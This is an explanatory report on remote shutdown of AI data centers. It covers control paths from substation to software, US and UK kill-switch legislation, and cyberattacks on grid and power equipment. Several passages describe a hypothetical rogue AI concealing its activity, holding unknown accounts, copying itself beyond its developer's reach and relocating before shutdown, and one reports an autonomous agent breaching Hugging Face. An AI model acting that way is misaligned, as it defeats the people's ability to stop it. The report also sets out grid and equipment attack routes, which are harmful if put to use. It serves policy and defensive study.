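# Remote shutdown of large computing facilities: cybersecurity and restart risks

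## What remote shutdown of a computing facility is and who may order it

Remote shutdown means stopping a computing facility, or the software running in it, by a command sent from elsewhere. The facilities at issue are large data centers, whose servers train AI models over weeks or months of continuous computation or run finished models for users (inference). One site can draw as much electricity as a mid-sized city. Several parties can already shut it down remotely. A grid operator can have its supply cut, the owner can open a breaker from a control room, an administrator can power servers down over a network, and the company whose model runs there can stop the program.

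In political debate, all of these are called kill switches. The term is usable if it is defined broadly, as any mechanism for stopping a computing system quickly, whether by cutting power or by stopping the software. Remote disconnection is a narrower term for cutting a facility's grid supply by a command from outside the site, usually one that opens a circuit breaker. The difference matters because the best-developed kill switch bill in the US Congress does not cover the electricity supply, while a Texas law that does is meant to prevent blackouts and is unrelated to AI going wrong.

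Industry has long used emergency shutdown systems. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites the safety systems that halt a refinery or chemical plant when conditions turn hazardous. Unlike a refinery's emergency system, which generally has one owner and one process to stop, an AI service usually depends on several companies, each with a different switch.

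### From the substation to the software

Power reaches a large AI campus over a high-voltage line that ends at a substation, where transformers lower the voltage. Circuit breakers at the substation can interrupt the full current. The utility owns some of these breakers, and the facility owner may own others, depending on the contract. The utility's control room can open its own breakers over a communications link. The grid operator, which balances supply and demand across a whole region, typically owns no breakers, so it instructs the utility to open them. Even the simplest form of shutdown therefore has a control path, the chain of people, networks and devices through which a command passes before it takes effect.

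Power from the substation goes to the switchgear, cabinets of additional breakers that divide the supply among buildings and halls. The switchgear belongs to the facility owner, whose staff can operate it on site or, at many facilities, from an operations center elsewhere. Opening one breaker can cut power to a single hall without affecting the rest of the campus.

Whether the computers stop when a breaker opens depends on where the breaker sits relative to the backup equipment. If it is upstream, on the grid side, the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a set of batteries and electronics, picks up the load at once and carries it for some minutes while the generators start. The generators then run for as long as they have fuel, and the servers may keep running without interruption. The same batteries give a facility its ride-through, the ability to stay connected and running through a short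 disturbance in grid voltage or frequency. If the breaker is downstream, between the UPS and the servers, the servers lose power immediately, with no time to save their state or shut down in an orderly way. An emergency power-off button in a data hall typically causes this kind of abrupt halt, and the owner and on-site staff control it, not the utility.

Backup power also varies considerably between sites. Some operators give training halls less backup than halls that serve customers, because a training run can resume from a checkpoint, a saved copy of its state. Others install their own gas turbines and rely much less on the grid. Cutting grid power could therefore stop one campus within minutes but leave another running for days.

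Each server board usually has a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that can switch the server on or off remotely and keeps working while the main processors are off. Anyone with the BMC's administrator credentials can use it to turn the server on or off. That may be the building's owner, a cloud company or a tenant who rents whole machines.

The remaining switches are software. A job scheduler assigns work to machines, and an administrator can use it to cancel a training run or block new ones while every server stays powered. Serving software passes users' requests to running copies of a model. The company that operates it can slow it, stop it, or revoke the access keys of one customer or all of them. These switches are the least drastic and the easiest to reverse, but they work only as long as the software carries out commands and the right people still control it.

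One company may own everything on its side of the substation, but often the ownership is split. A landlord, called a colocation operator, supplies the building and power, a cloud company rents out the servers, a developer supplies the model, and a deployer builds a product on it. A single service may also run in several buildings. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) says "there's no single plug to pull" because strong AI systems run across multiple computers and systems.

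### Which switch first, and why the grid comes last

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper that Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab dated October 28, put the possible responses in order. They had one situation in mind. An AI system has escaped the control of the company running it, and US officials want it stopped. Their ladder has six rungs, each with its own actor and its own way of failing:

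1. Detection and monitoring, by the developer or deployer. This fails if the system conceals what it is doing or nobody is watching closely enough.
2. Voluntary disconnection from the network and revocation of credentials, by the developer or cloud provider. The system may hold accounts that no human knows about.
3. Shutdown of the model, by its developer. Copies may already be running on machines that the developer does not control.
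4. Shutdown of the facility, by the data center operator. The operator may be unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time.
5. Compelled disconnection from the network, by the carriers, internet exchanges and colocation operators that connect the site. Officials would have to reach many private parties, a single missed path is a problem, and the legal authorities are ill-suited, untested or both.
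6. Disconnection from the electrical grid, by the utility, grid operator or government. Backup power keeps the facility running, or the system uses computers outside US jurisdiction.

Cutting grid power comes last because it is the least precise response and the costliest. The paper also describes it as a weak backstop, since neither federal nor state officials could currently do it both quickly and legally. If companies do not act voluntarily, the realistic option is to go to court. The paper lists five problems that could undermine an order to cut power, and its summary highlights the difficulty of physically locating the system, on-site backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainties. In two recent events, data centers kept running on backup power after being cut off from the grid.

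Running a model takes far less hardware than training it, so the sites that could run a given system are smaller, more numerous and harder to locate than the sites that could have trained it. Colgan and colleagues describe a hypothetical mid-sized firm that licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased capacity in a colocation building. The license restricts what the firm may build and sell, but it gives the developer no operational control over the adapted system or the hardware, so the developer cannot shut either down. Cutting power to the building, if it worked, would also stop other tenants' servers.

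The paper deliberately considers a moderately dangerous AI system on identifiable hardware, where officials would still want lawful authority to shut it down and would not have it in time. It suggests this case is harder than a civilizational emergency, in which people might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. Shutdown measures short of cutting grid power can fail because the developer is unwilling or unable to act, because the company's own credentials and monitoring are compromised, or because nobody can agree quickly enough that control has been lost. The paper warns that a capable AI system could try to cause these failures, or move elsewhere before an order arrives.

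The legal argument for calling a grid cut a "weak backstop" looks strong for the United States, the only country the paper covers. The physical argument depends on the site. A facility with generators can run until its fuel is gone, so a grid cut is useless if a system must stop within the hour but quite useful if it must stop within the week. The paper is also about sites where models are in active use. A training campus that draws hundreds of megawatts is hard to hide, and if its owner has economized on backup power, opening the substation breaker may stop it very quickly. The batteries and generators that hinder a deliberate shutdown also protect a site from accidental or malicious disconnection, so the sites that are easiest to shut down by order are also the most vulnerable to such disconnections.

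In a CSET analysis published on November 12, Feldgoise and colleagues add a detail missing from the ladder by identifying an "intervention owner" at each level of the system. This is the party with technical control over the switch and the ability to carry out an order, and it need not be the developer or even the owner of the technology. They also observe that every level has both surgical and blunt switches. A network operator can block one address or many, and someone with control of the hardware can disconnect a single chip or an entire data center. Broader actions may do more collateral damage.

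This makes it hard to rank interventions on a single ladder. Disconnecting one chip is a physical intervention, yet it disrupts far less than a developer's withdrawal of a model on which thousands of businesses depend. "Software first, electricity last" is a decent rule for judging precision within one building but not for judging harm to the outside world. Feldgoise and colleagues would have officials start from the incident instead, by establishing where it originates, what the least disruptive effective intervention is, who is responsible for that intervention and how to reach them, and how anyone will verify that it worked. An official with legal authority to intervene still has no control path without knowing whom to call.

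Some developers are trying to make shutdown faster by removing people from the process. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI has since overhauled its response system, Axios reported, and its stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Such procedures can act faster than any committee, but they also remove the person who might notice a false alarm.

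### The legal powers

Texas has the clearest existing power to cut electricity. Senate Bill 6, enacted in 2025, provides for cutting supply to very large electricity customers, including data centers, during a firm load shed, when a grid operator deliberately disconnects customers to prevent a wider blackout. The trigger is a shortage on the grid, regardless of what the servers are computing, so officials could not use the statute to shut down a data center simply because they objected to an AI system running there.

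The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), by contrast, covers the shutdown of AI systems and does not address the electricity supply. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the House as H.R. 9917 on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security would require covered companies to maintain the technical ability to stop inference, to end all user access or suspend particular accounts, and to shut the AI system down. These duties would apply to companies that operate an AI system and offer it to others, but not to utilities or to landlords who only house the servers. A company could comply by cutting its own power, but the bill gives no outside party the authority to cut it. DW accurately described the mechanism as disabling or throttling technical processes, not as a physical switch.

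The bill covers only the largest companies. The computing power used to develop the system must cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices, and the company must have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. The emergency power depends on a "covered incident", which includes unintended conduct by the system that kills ten or more people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage, as well as several kinds of loss of control. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any proportionate action after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The department would also have to weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and consider a graduated scheme, in which a company might first slow the system, restrict one capability, or move dependent operations to a backup.

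A company under an order must preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its telemetry, tell users how the order may affect them, and confirm that it has complied. The department then checks by audit or inspection. An abrupt halt can make it hard to meet the duty to preserve evidence, because it can destroy data the machines had not yet written to disk. Ordinary violations would cost up to $2 million a day, and violations of the emergency provisions up to $20 million.

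The bill covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing, and only companies that offer the system to third parties. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the Hugging Face breach began during an internal evaluation of a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill might therefore not have covered the incident that prompted it. It also seems not to cover a large cluster training a model that no customer has yet used.

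A British proposal would allow broader shutdowns than the House bill. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would let ministers make regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of data centers or of AI systems in them. Labour MP Alex Sobel drafted the amendment, with cosponsors from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru. The Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a compromise of important networks, and that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk.

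| Measure | Who orders | What stops | How fast | Appeal | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Senate Bill 6 | Grid operator, through the utility | Grid supply to very large customers | At once, during a firm load shed | None before the cut | Law since 2025 |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Secretary of Homeland Security | Inference, user access or the AI system | No fixed deadline; the company confirms "as soon as practicable" | Petition to the Secretary within 48 hours, with the order still in force; D.C. Circuit within 60 days | In the House Homeland Security Committee in late November 2026 |
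| UK amendment NC12 | Secretary of State | Data centers, or AI systems in them | No fixed deadline; report to Parliament within seven days | High Court relief against enforcement action, with compensation possible | Awaiting consideration by the Commons in the first half of 2026 |

The appeal provisions determine how long a mistaken order would last. Under the House bill, the Secretary has five days to rule on a company's petition, and the company could remain shut down during that time. If the Secretary doesn't respond, the petition is refused. The British text lets the High Court confirm, vary or cancel requirements and award compensation, but it expressly grants a right of appeal only against enforcement action, such as closing premises or turning systems off, and not against the original direction.

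Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require AI companies to build an emergency off button for their superintelligent models. It is probably S. 5417, the Senate bill that Feldgoise and colleagues list among recent kill switch proposals. Kennedy asked for unanimous consent, which a single objection defeats, and did not get it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected in mid-September, arguing that Congress could kill innovation by acting in haste before it understood the technology, as reported in Anadolu Agency's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi* (2026). His objection blocked the request without a vote on the bill's merits.

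On September 18, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order to accelerate independent oversight of AI and advance the creation of a kill switch, but the state does not yet have a switch it can use.

Lieu's bill has the better prospects. Broadband Breakfast reported that Lieu wants it passed in the session after the November election, and that he joins the House Democratic leadership in January, when the party takes control of the chamber. But in late November the bill was still in committee.

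Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would do it. This criticism applies to the House bill, which does not cover how a company should authenticate an order that appears to come from the department, or on what conditions the company may restart. It applies only partly to the British amendment. Regulations under the amendment would have to require secure communication channels for shutdown orders, the equipment to carry them out, and regular emergency exercises. They would also have to set out a process of incident reporting and repair before a data center could resume operations.

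Those provisions touch on two practical risks that often get little attention in the argument over legal authority. The switch may stop a facility when no emergency justifies it, because of an attacker, a faulty sensor or an official's mistake. This is a false trigger. It may also fail to work when someone needs it, which engineers call failure on demand. Measures against one risk can worsen the other, since every extra confirmation that guards against a false trigger can also delay a genuine order.

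When a facility restarts, power and cooling have to return in a workable order, and a training run needs an intact checkpoint to resume from. Services that restart with a large backlog of requests can fall into a metastable failure, an overload that sustains itself after its original cause has gone. Operators usually address these risks with a staged restart, bringing equipment and services back in a planned order and at a limited rate.

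## How a grid operator disconnects a facility and how that path can be attacked

In Texas, an order to disconnect a data center would start at the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state. The order would go by phone to a utility's control room, then over a communications link and through two small industrial computers to a circuit breaker in a substation. Attackers have broken into much of the same kind of equipment in Ukraine and Poland, so the weak points are fairly well known.

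### Who can lose power, and with how much warning

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025) contains three separate powers over big electricity customers, and secondary accounts tend to run them together.

Section 39.170(a) provides the power to force a disconnection. Before a utility connects a customer at transmission voltage, meaning directly to the high-voltage network, it must have a protocol and any necessary equipment in place to curtail the customer's load during a firm load shed. The provision covers loads connected after December 31, 2025, and exempts critical industrial customers and critical natural gas facilities. It sets no megawatt threshold or notice period. The utility only has to confer with the customer "to the extent feasible" to coordinate the curtailment.

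Section 39.170(b) sets up a voluntary service in which ERCOT buys demand reductions from customers of at least 75 MW. ERCOT gives them 24 hours' notice of an expected emergency and requires them to keep their demand reduced until the alert ends or they can safely restore it.

Section 37.0561(e) falls between the two. It covers customers above 75 MW, a threshold the state's Public Utility Commission may lower, if their backup generators can supply at least half of their on-site demand. Once ERCOT has used nearly all the services it can buy on the market, it may have the utility order these customers to either run their generators or cut their load. The law requires "reasonable notice" but doesn't specify how many hours.

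Utility Dive applied the 75 MW threshold to mandatory disconnection. In *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*, the law firm Butler Snow interprets the mandatory part as covering every non-critical load served at transmission voltage and connected after the cutoff date. The enrolled text supports the law firm's interpretation, as does *Texas Senate Bill 6* (Van Winkle, 2025), a presentation by a commission attorney that lists the 24-hour notice under the voluntary service only. The threshold hardly matters for AI campuses, since most are far above 75 MW. The notice is much more important because a day is ample time to save a training run, while a few minutes may not be.

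The commission adopted its interconnection standards on September 18, 2026. DiGangi (2026), in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*, reported that the commission had dropped a non-refundable fee from its March proposal and extended the deadlines for energizing a site. The standards implement section 37.0561, so they are relevant to the order to run backup generators. In October 2025, Van Winkle had said it was still undecided whether forced disconnection would need a separate rule.

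Section 39.170(a) does not cover campuses that connected before 2026. New ones are connecting slowly, if at all, because in August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered a pause on data center connections while the state audits a 474 GW queue of requests.

### From ERCOT's order to the breaker

ERCOT orders a firm load shed at Level 3, the highest level of an energy emergency. Under its operating guide (ERCOT, 2022), it declares Level 3 when it cannot keep its fast-acting reserves above 1,500 MW, or when the grid's frequency, normally 60 hertz, stays below 59.91 hertz for 25 consecutive minutes. It then directs the utilities that operate transmission lines to shed load in 100 MW blocks, divided among the utilities by their share of peak demand, aiming to restore the reserves within 30 minutes. Disconnecting a single large campus could provide several of those blocks, which is part of the law's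 appeal. An energy executive told Utility Dive that millions of households lost power in the February 2021 freeze while nearby industrial sites kept running.

An attacker would have to fake a shortage to provoke such an order. Faking the frequency is nearly hopeless, because it is the same across the whole grid and any utility can measure it. The reserve figure is easier to fake, since ERCOT calculates it from data that power plants send in. ERCOT's *Power Operations Bulletin # 2038* (2026), a revision of its control-room procedures that took effect on September 1, tells operators dealing with an overloaded line to compare the measured value with a computed estimate before they act, which would catch crude falsification.

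The grid operator gives the order by voice over a hotline. ERCOT requires three-part communication, in which its operator gives the instruction, the utility repeats it, and the operator confirms that the repeat was correct. This catches a misheard number but doesn't prove who is calling. An impostor would need access to the hotline, or a plausible reason to use another line, and enough jargon to sound convincing. Voice cloning has made the impersonation easier. A better safeguard is that ERCOT announces each emergency level to all utilities and posts it on its website, so an order that reached only one utility should look suspicious. But the person who takes the call has little time to notice. GVEC, a Texas electric cooperative, tells its members that it gets no warning before a Level 3 alert and must start outages within minutes.

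To disconnect a facility, a utility operator finds the breaker on a screen and clicks to open it. The software behind the screen, SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), collects measurements from substations and sends commands to them. An attacker with stolen credentials and a route in from the office network can use the same screen and needs little knowledge of the equipment beyond what is displayed. Utilities defend the control room by separating its network from the office network and requiring a second login factor for remote access.

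The disconnect command travels to the substation over fiber, microwave, a leased line or a cellular connection. An attacker can tap the link, but taking over another device on the same network is usually more practical. Encryption, firewalls at both ends and a network configuration that prevents connected devices from reaching one another all help protect against these attacks.

In the substation, a remote terminal unit (RTU), a small industrial computer, turns the message into an electrical signal. An intruder who reaches the RTU over the network can send it a false command, or log in and disable it. The defenses are to change its passwords, have it accept only software updates with a valid digital signature, and check who sent each command.

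A protective relay next to the RTU measures current and voltage and trips the breaker on its own when it detects a fault. Depending on the design, the RTU's signal passes through the relay or goes directly to the breaker. Anyone who can change the relay's settings could make it trip the breaker when there is no fault. They could also stop it from tripping during a short circuit, which endangers equipment and people. Good practice is to put engineering access to relays on its own restricted network and to raise an alarm when settings change.

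The breaker is the hardest part to attack remotely because commands reach it only through the relay or the RTU. To attack it directly, someone would have to get past the fence. Breakers generally have a local switch that disables remote commands, so a crew on site can take back control.

ERCOT forbids utilities to reverse emergency actions or restore load without its specific authorization, so closing the breaker again requires another order. If the original order was forged, the call to request reconnection would expose the forgery, probably within minutes, but the servers behind the breaker may have stopped by then.

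The same chain has to work in a real shortage. ERCOT's *Transmission and Security Desk Operating Procedure* (2024) includes a weekly hotline test and a monthly test of a satellite phone bridge. For restarting the grid after a blackout, ERCOT requires backup communications that can run for 72 hours without outside power.

Texas also has automatic load shedding, in which relays open breakers when frequency or voltage falls too far. Because this requires no order, an attacker has no message to forge and would have to alter the relay settings. ERCOT's *TAC Report* (2024) describes a rule change to clarify how automatic shedding fits with manual shedding.

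### Grid protocols that do not check the sender

North American utilities mostly use the DNP3 protocol between the control room and the RTU. European ones often use IEC 60870-5-104, a standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission. Both grew out of 1990s designs for slow serial lines joining one control room to a handful of substations. A command contains the RTU's address, the type of action and the number of the output to switch. On a serial line, it is sent with a checksum so the RTU can discard messages garbled by noise.

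The basic command doesn't include proof of who sent it. The original engineers didn't need that proof, because only the control room was connected to the other end of the wire. Utilities later moved the same messages onto internet-style networks, where many machines can send them, and an RTU without added security still acts on a well-formed command from anyone who can reach it. Some RTUs accept commands only from listed network addresses, but an intruder may be able to forge or take over one of those addresses. Both protocols offer a two-step command, in which the control room selects an output, waits for the RTU to confirm the selection and then orders it to operate. This prevents accidents, but an attacker can send both messages.

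DNP3 Secure Authentication, part of a 2012 standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, adds a challenge. When an order to operate a breaker arrives, the RTU holds it and returns a random number *r*. The control room combines *r* with the command *m* and a secret key *K* that both ends hold, and sends back the result:

*tag* = HMAC(*K*, *r* ‖ *m*)

HMAC is a keyed hash, which is easy to compute with the key and infeasible to compute without it, and ‖ joins the two values end to end. The RTU repeats the calculation and carries out the command only if the results match. An attacker can't reuse a recording of the exchange, because the next random number will be different. The protocol also has a mode that saves a round trip by putting the tag in the command itself. Neither mode encrypts the messages.

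The IEC 62351 standards add similar protections to the international protocols. One part protects the connection with TLS, the encryption used for web browsing, and another authenticates individual commands with a challenge like the one in DNP3. Other parts cover key management and which roles may issue which commands.

Utilities have been slow to adopt command authentication because RTUs stay in service for decades and many older ones cannot run the cryptography. Utilities also have to distribute and renew keys across all their substations, and if a key has expired when an emergency occurs, the disconnect command will fail. Even perfect authentication would not stop an intruder at a genuine control-room workstation, because the intruder's commands would carry a valid tag.

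### What attackers have done in Ukraine and Poland

The first cyberattack publicly known to have caused a power cut took place in Ukraine on December 23, 2015. The attackers had spent months inside the networks of three regional distribution companies. They used stolen credentials to open breakers through the operators' own workstations, which took about 30 substations offline at one company alone. The attack cut power to about 225,000 customers, according to a US government alert.

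The attackers put at least as much effort into keeping the breakers open as into opening them. They overwrote the software of the converters that linked substations to the control rooms, wiped workstations, interfered with backup power and flooded a call center's phone lines. Crews then drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. Power returned within about six hours, but the companies worked without full remote control for months.

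A year later, on December 17, 2016, malware that the security company ESET named Industroyer cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour by attacking a single transmission substation. It could issue commands in several grid protocols, including IEC 60870-5-104, without using an operator's screen. It could also repeat an "open" command in a loop, so a breaker that operators closed from the control room would open again.

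Industroyer also included a tool for disabling protective relays, but the tool failed. Joe Slowik of the security company Dragos argued in 2019 that it was central to the plan. In his account, the attackers expected operators to hurry to the site and close the breakers by hand, which could have damaged equipment if the relays weren't working. If Slowik is right, the 2016 attack was meant to exploit manual reclosing, which had worked so well as a remedy in 2015. A crew sent to reconnect a data center after a suspected attack would need to check the relays first.

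Industroyer2, found in April 2022, was a smaller program that used only IEC 60870-5-104 and had its targets' equipment addresses written into it. Ukraine's computer emergency response team said it had stopped the attack before it caused an outage. The attackers had evidently reused their earlier code, but they still had to learn the layout of each target. Because each target requires this preparation, a large set of separately run sites has some protection.

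The attacks in Poland on December 29, 2025, disabled remote control but left the power on. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency response team, covers attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a heat and power plant that supplies nearly half a million customers. At the farms, the intruders got in through internet-facing firewalls that accepted a password without a second factor. They damaged remote terminal units (RTUs) and, in two cases, protective relays. Many of these devices still had factory passwords. Some of the RTUs could check the signature on new software, but nobody had turned the feature on.

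The grid operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating. If the same thing happened at a data center's substation during a Texas power shortage, the campus would keep drawing power and the utility would have to send someone to open the breaker. This would be a failure on demand, and an attacker could cause it without forging any commands.

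Sources disagree about how close Poland came to a blackout. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* quotes a senior minister who said the attacks came "very close" to blacking out almost 500,000 people. CERT Polska wrote that the attackers had enough access to disrupt generation at the farms, but that losing all 30 would not have destabilized the grid. CERT Polska's technical analysis is better evidence about the farms than the minister's statement. At the large heat plant, security software blocked the attackers' data-wiping program.

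A second, smaller heat plant fared worse, and its case is more worrying for remote disconnection. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), the attackers moved from a wind farm into a private cellular network that a grid operator used to communicate with its remote sites. From there they reached a controller at the plant that still had its factory password. On December 29 they stopped the controllers of a steam turbine and a water treatment system and locked the staff out with a new password. The staff first blamed a contractor's mistake. They reset the controllers and reloaded backups, and none of the plant's customers lost heat or electricity.

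The grid operator required all control traffic at the wind farm to use DNP3 over a serial link, which limits what an intruder at the farm can do to the operator's own systems. It set no requirement for the cellular router's administrative interface, and the intruder got in through that interface. The private cellular network let any connected device reach any other, a configuration that CERT Polska found to be common in Poland and believes is widespread abroad. If a data center's RTU were on such a network, an intruder could reach it through a poorly protected wind farm on the same network. CERT Polska now advises companies to isolate devices from one another and to treat a private cellular network they do not control as if it were the internet.

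The Hacker News (2026) reported that CERT Polska blamed a group linked to Center 16 of Russia's Federal Security Service, while ESET and Dragos had pointed with moderate confidence to a different group. According to The Record, a formal attribution to the Federal Security Service followed in July 2026, though CERT Polska has not attributed the attack on the smaller plant. The practical advice does not depend on who was responsible. *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, tells operators to change default passwords immediately and to make their suppliers do the same.

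### From smart meters to data centers

Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria warned in *Who Controls the Off Switch?* (2010) that attackers could use smart meters to black out a country. Energy companies were starting to install hundreds of millions of meters with a remote off switch, mainly so that they could move customers who had not paid onto prepayment. Until then, Anderson and Fuloria argued, an attacker had to target power stations and transmission lines, which were increasingly well defended. With the meters, anyone who obtained the commands and their cryptographic keys could cut off households in enormous numbers, which they compared to a nuclear strike. Their remedies included shared control, so that no party could give the order alone.

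A few hundred data centers are a very different target from millions of meters, but the difference in electricity use is smaller than the numbers suggest. An average American home draws about 1.2 kW, so a 500 MW campus uses about as much electricity as 400,000 homes, and it may depend on a handful of breakers. A patient attacker could conceivably target a few hundred sites, given what the intruders in Ukraine did by hand in one afternoon.

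The argument is weaker for data centers in other respects. A single flaw in a common meter design can expose millions of homes, whereas data centers connect through many utilities with different equipment. Meters have to be cheap, but a campus that costs billions can afford a well-guarded RTU and staff who will notice when something is wrong. Recovery would also be faster, because crews can visit a few hundred substations in a day or so, while visiting every home in a country would take months. Data centers also usually have backup power, which most households lack.

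The argument still mostly holds where many sites share a cellular network, a contractor who reuses passwords, a control center, or a hotline that can order them all off at once. The Polish attackers got as far as they did partly because the farms were similar. A coordinated disconnection of data centers would also disturb the grid by removing so much demand at once. Henry (2026), in *Large Load Risk*, put the drop in demand at roughly 3,000 MW when data centers in Northern Virginia switched to backup power after a line fault on July 22, 2026, with no attacker involved.

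An attacker can halt a site with little backup power just by opening the breaker, and reclosing it ten minutes later does not undo the halt. At a site with more backup power, the attacker would also have to block reconnection until the generators ran low on fuel.

The British government has applied similar reasoning to companies that control other people's electricity use. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, to which amendment NC12 would add shutdown powers, would regulate "large load controllers". These companies can remotely adjust the consumption of smart appliances, such as car chargers and heating systems, with a combined load of 300 MW or more. Older rules for energy companies might not cover them, because they need not own a power station or a power line. But an intruder in their servers could suddenly switch as much load as a medium-sized power station produces. The bill would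 require them to manage that risk and report serious incidents.

The bill puts data centers in a separate category, and a utility that can open a campus's breaker is not a load controller in this sense. The US grid security standards use the same 300 MW threshold, placing stricter duties on common control systems that shed at least that much load without an operator's action. Disconnection under section 39.170(a) would normally involve an operator, so that criterion would not apply even where one control room could switch off several campuses. Other criteria may still cover the control room, depending on what else it operates.

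## Off switches inside the facility: power equipment, server controllers and chips

Opening a utility's breaker may not stop any servers, because the breaker is on the grid side of the facility's batteries. Equipment inside the building can stop servers immediately, whether or not the grid is supplying power. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) can cut its output, a switched power strip can turn off one outlet, and a baseboard management controller (BMC) can power down one machine. Researchers have also proposed chips that would stop computing without a current license. Most of this equipment takes commands over a network so that staff don't have to walk to it. Its published flaws are mostly ordinary, such as built-in passwords and firmware that a device installs without checking its origin.

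### Power equipment

A UPS can cut power to everything connected to its output, which may be a whole data hall for a large unit or a rack or server room for a small one. The generators usually feed the servers through the UPS, so they can't keep them running if the UPS cuts its output. Facility staff access the UPS through a network card, and the manufacturer often has its own connection for monitoring the batteries and delivering updates.

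The security company Armis (2022) gave the name TLStorm to three flaws in Schneider Electric's APC Smart-UPS units, where the weak point was the connection to the manufacturer. Models with SmartConnect open an encrypted connection to Schneider's cloud when they start up or lose contact with it. One flaw let an attacker corrupt a unit's memory while the unit reassembled incoming data. Another let an attacker skip authentication by confusing the exchange that sets up the connection. Both scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity, and neither required a password or a mistake by the user.

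The third flaw was that the units did not properly check the signature on new firmware, the software built into the device. An attacker could install a modified version over the network or from a USB stick and control how the UPS behaved, including whether it supplied power. An advisory from Mississippi's state IT department, *Multiple Vulnerabilities in Schneider Electric APC Smart-UPS* (2022), however, describes this attack as possible only with a leaked key. Schneider's first updates fixed the two connection flaws in two product series but only partly fixed the firmware check, and they did not cover every affected product line.

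TLStorm would not have stopped an AI campus, because the Smart-UPS units it affected mostly protect racks and small rooms. Large halls use much bigger equipment of a different design. But big sites often use small units to back up network switches and building controls, and losing those systems can leave operators unable to see what is happening even if the servers stay on.

A switched power strip, or power distribution unit (PDU), has a network port and a relay behind each outlet. Administrators can use it to restart a frozen server from another city, but an intruder who gains control of it can turn off a rack. In 2023 the security company Trellix found five flaws in one such product, Dataprobe's iBoot PDU. The most serious, according to iTnews' *Data centres vulnerable, researchers tell DEF CON*, was that the device unpacked outside data without checking that it was safe. The others included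 a built-in password, a way to bypass the login and a flaw that let an attacker run commands on the device. Dataprobe had sold the product since 2016, and thousands were in use, many for digital signs and telecommunications sites.

Trellix also found four flaws in CyberPower's facility management software, PowerPanel Enterprise, one of which was again a built-in password. Such software shows the state of many UPS units and power strips on one screen and can usually control them too. It is a better target than any single device because an intruder who gets in can see the whole site as the operator does and doesn't need a separate flaw for each product. Both companies released fixes, in version 2.6.9 of PowerPanel Enterprise and in an August 2023 firmware update for the iBoot.

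Similar flaws have since turned up in equipment closer to what AI data centers use. In May 2025 CISA published an advisory on two of Vertiv's Liebert communication cards, which connect power and cooling units to a network. One flaw let an attacker bypass the login, and another could let an attacker run code on the card. Vertiv released updates for both.

Operators tend to wait for scheduled maintenance to install the updates, because a facility may have to move a hall onto a second power path before it can safely restart a UPS. Until then, the best protection is to keep power equipment off any network that office computers or the internet can reach, and to turn off the manufacturer's connection if nobody uses it.

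### Emergency power-off buttons

The emergency power-off button is a much older device, usually found beside the exit of a data hall. It is for firefighters and anyone who sees a colleague receiving an electric shock. Pressing it trips the breakers between the UPS and the servers, signals the UPS to stop supplying power, and in many designs stops the cooling too. The button cuts backup power because a live UPS would still endanger anyone using a fire hose.

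A basic emergency power-off button has no network connection, so a remote attacker can't press it. Some sites connect the shutdown circuit to the fire alarm or the building management system. An attacker may then reach the circuit through software, and a faulty smoke detector may trigger it.

Wiring an emergency off button involves a choice between risking accidental shutdowns and risking that the button fails when needed. In a normally closed circuit, a small current flows constantly, and pressing the button interrupts it. A broken wire also interrupts the current, which cuts power to the hall. In a normally open circuit, pressing the button completes the circuit. A broken wire then causes no outage, but it disables the button, and nobody may find out until an emergency. Some designs monitor the wire and raise an alarm when it breaks, which largely solves the problem but adds equipment to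 maintain.

Operators dislike these buttons because one mistaken press abruptly halts the entire hall. The US electrical code requires this kind of disconnect mainly where a designer uses its relaxed wiring rules for computer rooms, and some operators follow the ordinary wiring rules partly to avoid installing one.

### Server controllers

A BMC can work while its server is off because it runs on the small amount of standby power that a plugged-in server still draws. It has its own processor, memory and network connection, so an administrator can also use it to remotely install new firmware or read the server's temperature. The *July 2 Advisory* from Censys, a company that scans the internet for exposed devices, notes that BMC firmware is outside the operating system's control and has full access to the machine's resources.

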